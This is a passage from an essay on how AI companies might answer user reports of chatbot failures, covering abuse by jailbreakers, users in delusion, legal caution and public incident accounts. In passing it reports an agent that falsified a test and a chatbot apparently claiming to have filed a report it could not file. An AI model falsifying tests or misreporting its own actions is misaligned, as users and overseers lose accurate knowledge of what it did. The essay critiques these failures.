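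Detailed replies could also help people who abuse the system. Someone trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot could report its responses and learn from the replies which tricks the company had noticed. This is a good reason to keep replies short when a report involves weapons or hacking, but a much weaker reason to withhold an explanation from a user whose agent falsified a test.

Replies to people in the middle of a delusion need particular care. If Brooks had written on May 17, when he thought security agencies were watching him, he might have taken an official message about a "high-severity incident" as proof that his discovery was real. An automated template might use that wording, but a trained person could avoid it and suggest that he talk to someone he trusted.

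Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. The frankest sentence OpenAI sent Brooks now appears in a lawsuit against the company. A cautious lawyer would tell the support team never to write such a sentence again, and the next person in Brooks's position might get only the advice about nicknames. Courts and lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting how far plaintiffs can use an early acknowledgment as an admission of fault, but that would also take useful evidence away from people who were harmed.

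One public answer can replace thousands of private ones when a fault affects many people. In its published accounts of its technical faults in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic told users what had gone wrong, when it began and what the company had changed. A receipt page could link to such an account once engineers had matched the report to a known fault. This would not work for a case as personal as Brooks's, or for a fault the company has not yet identified.

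A company can train its chatbot to describe the reporting process accurately, whatever it decides about replying to reports. When a user asks ChatGPT to report itself, it should say that it can't contact anyone at OpenAI and explain how the user can. OpenAI could test this before each launch by simulating several hundred conversations in which users make this request, including long and emotional ones, and counting how often the model claims to have filed a report.
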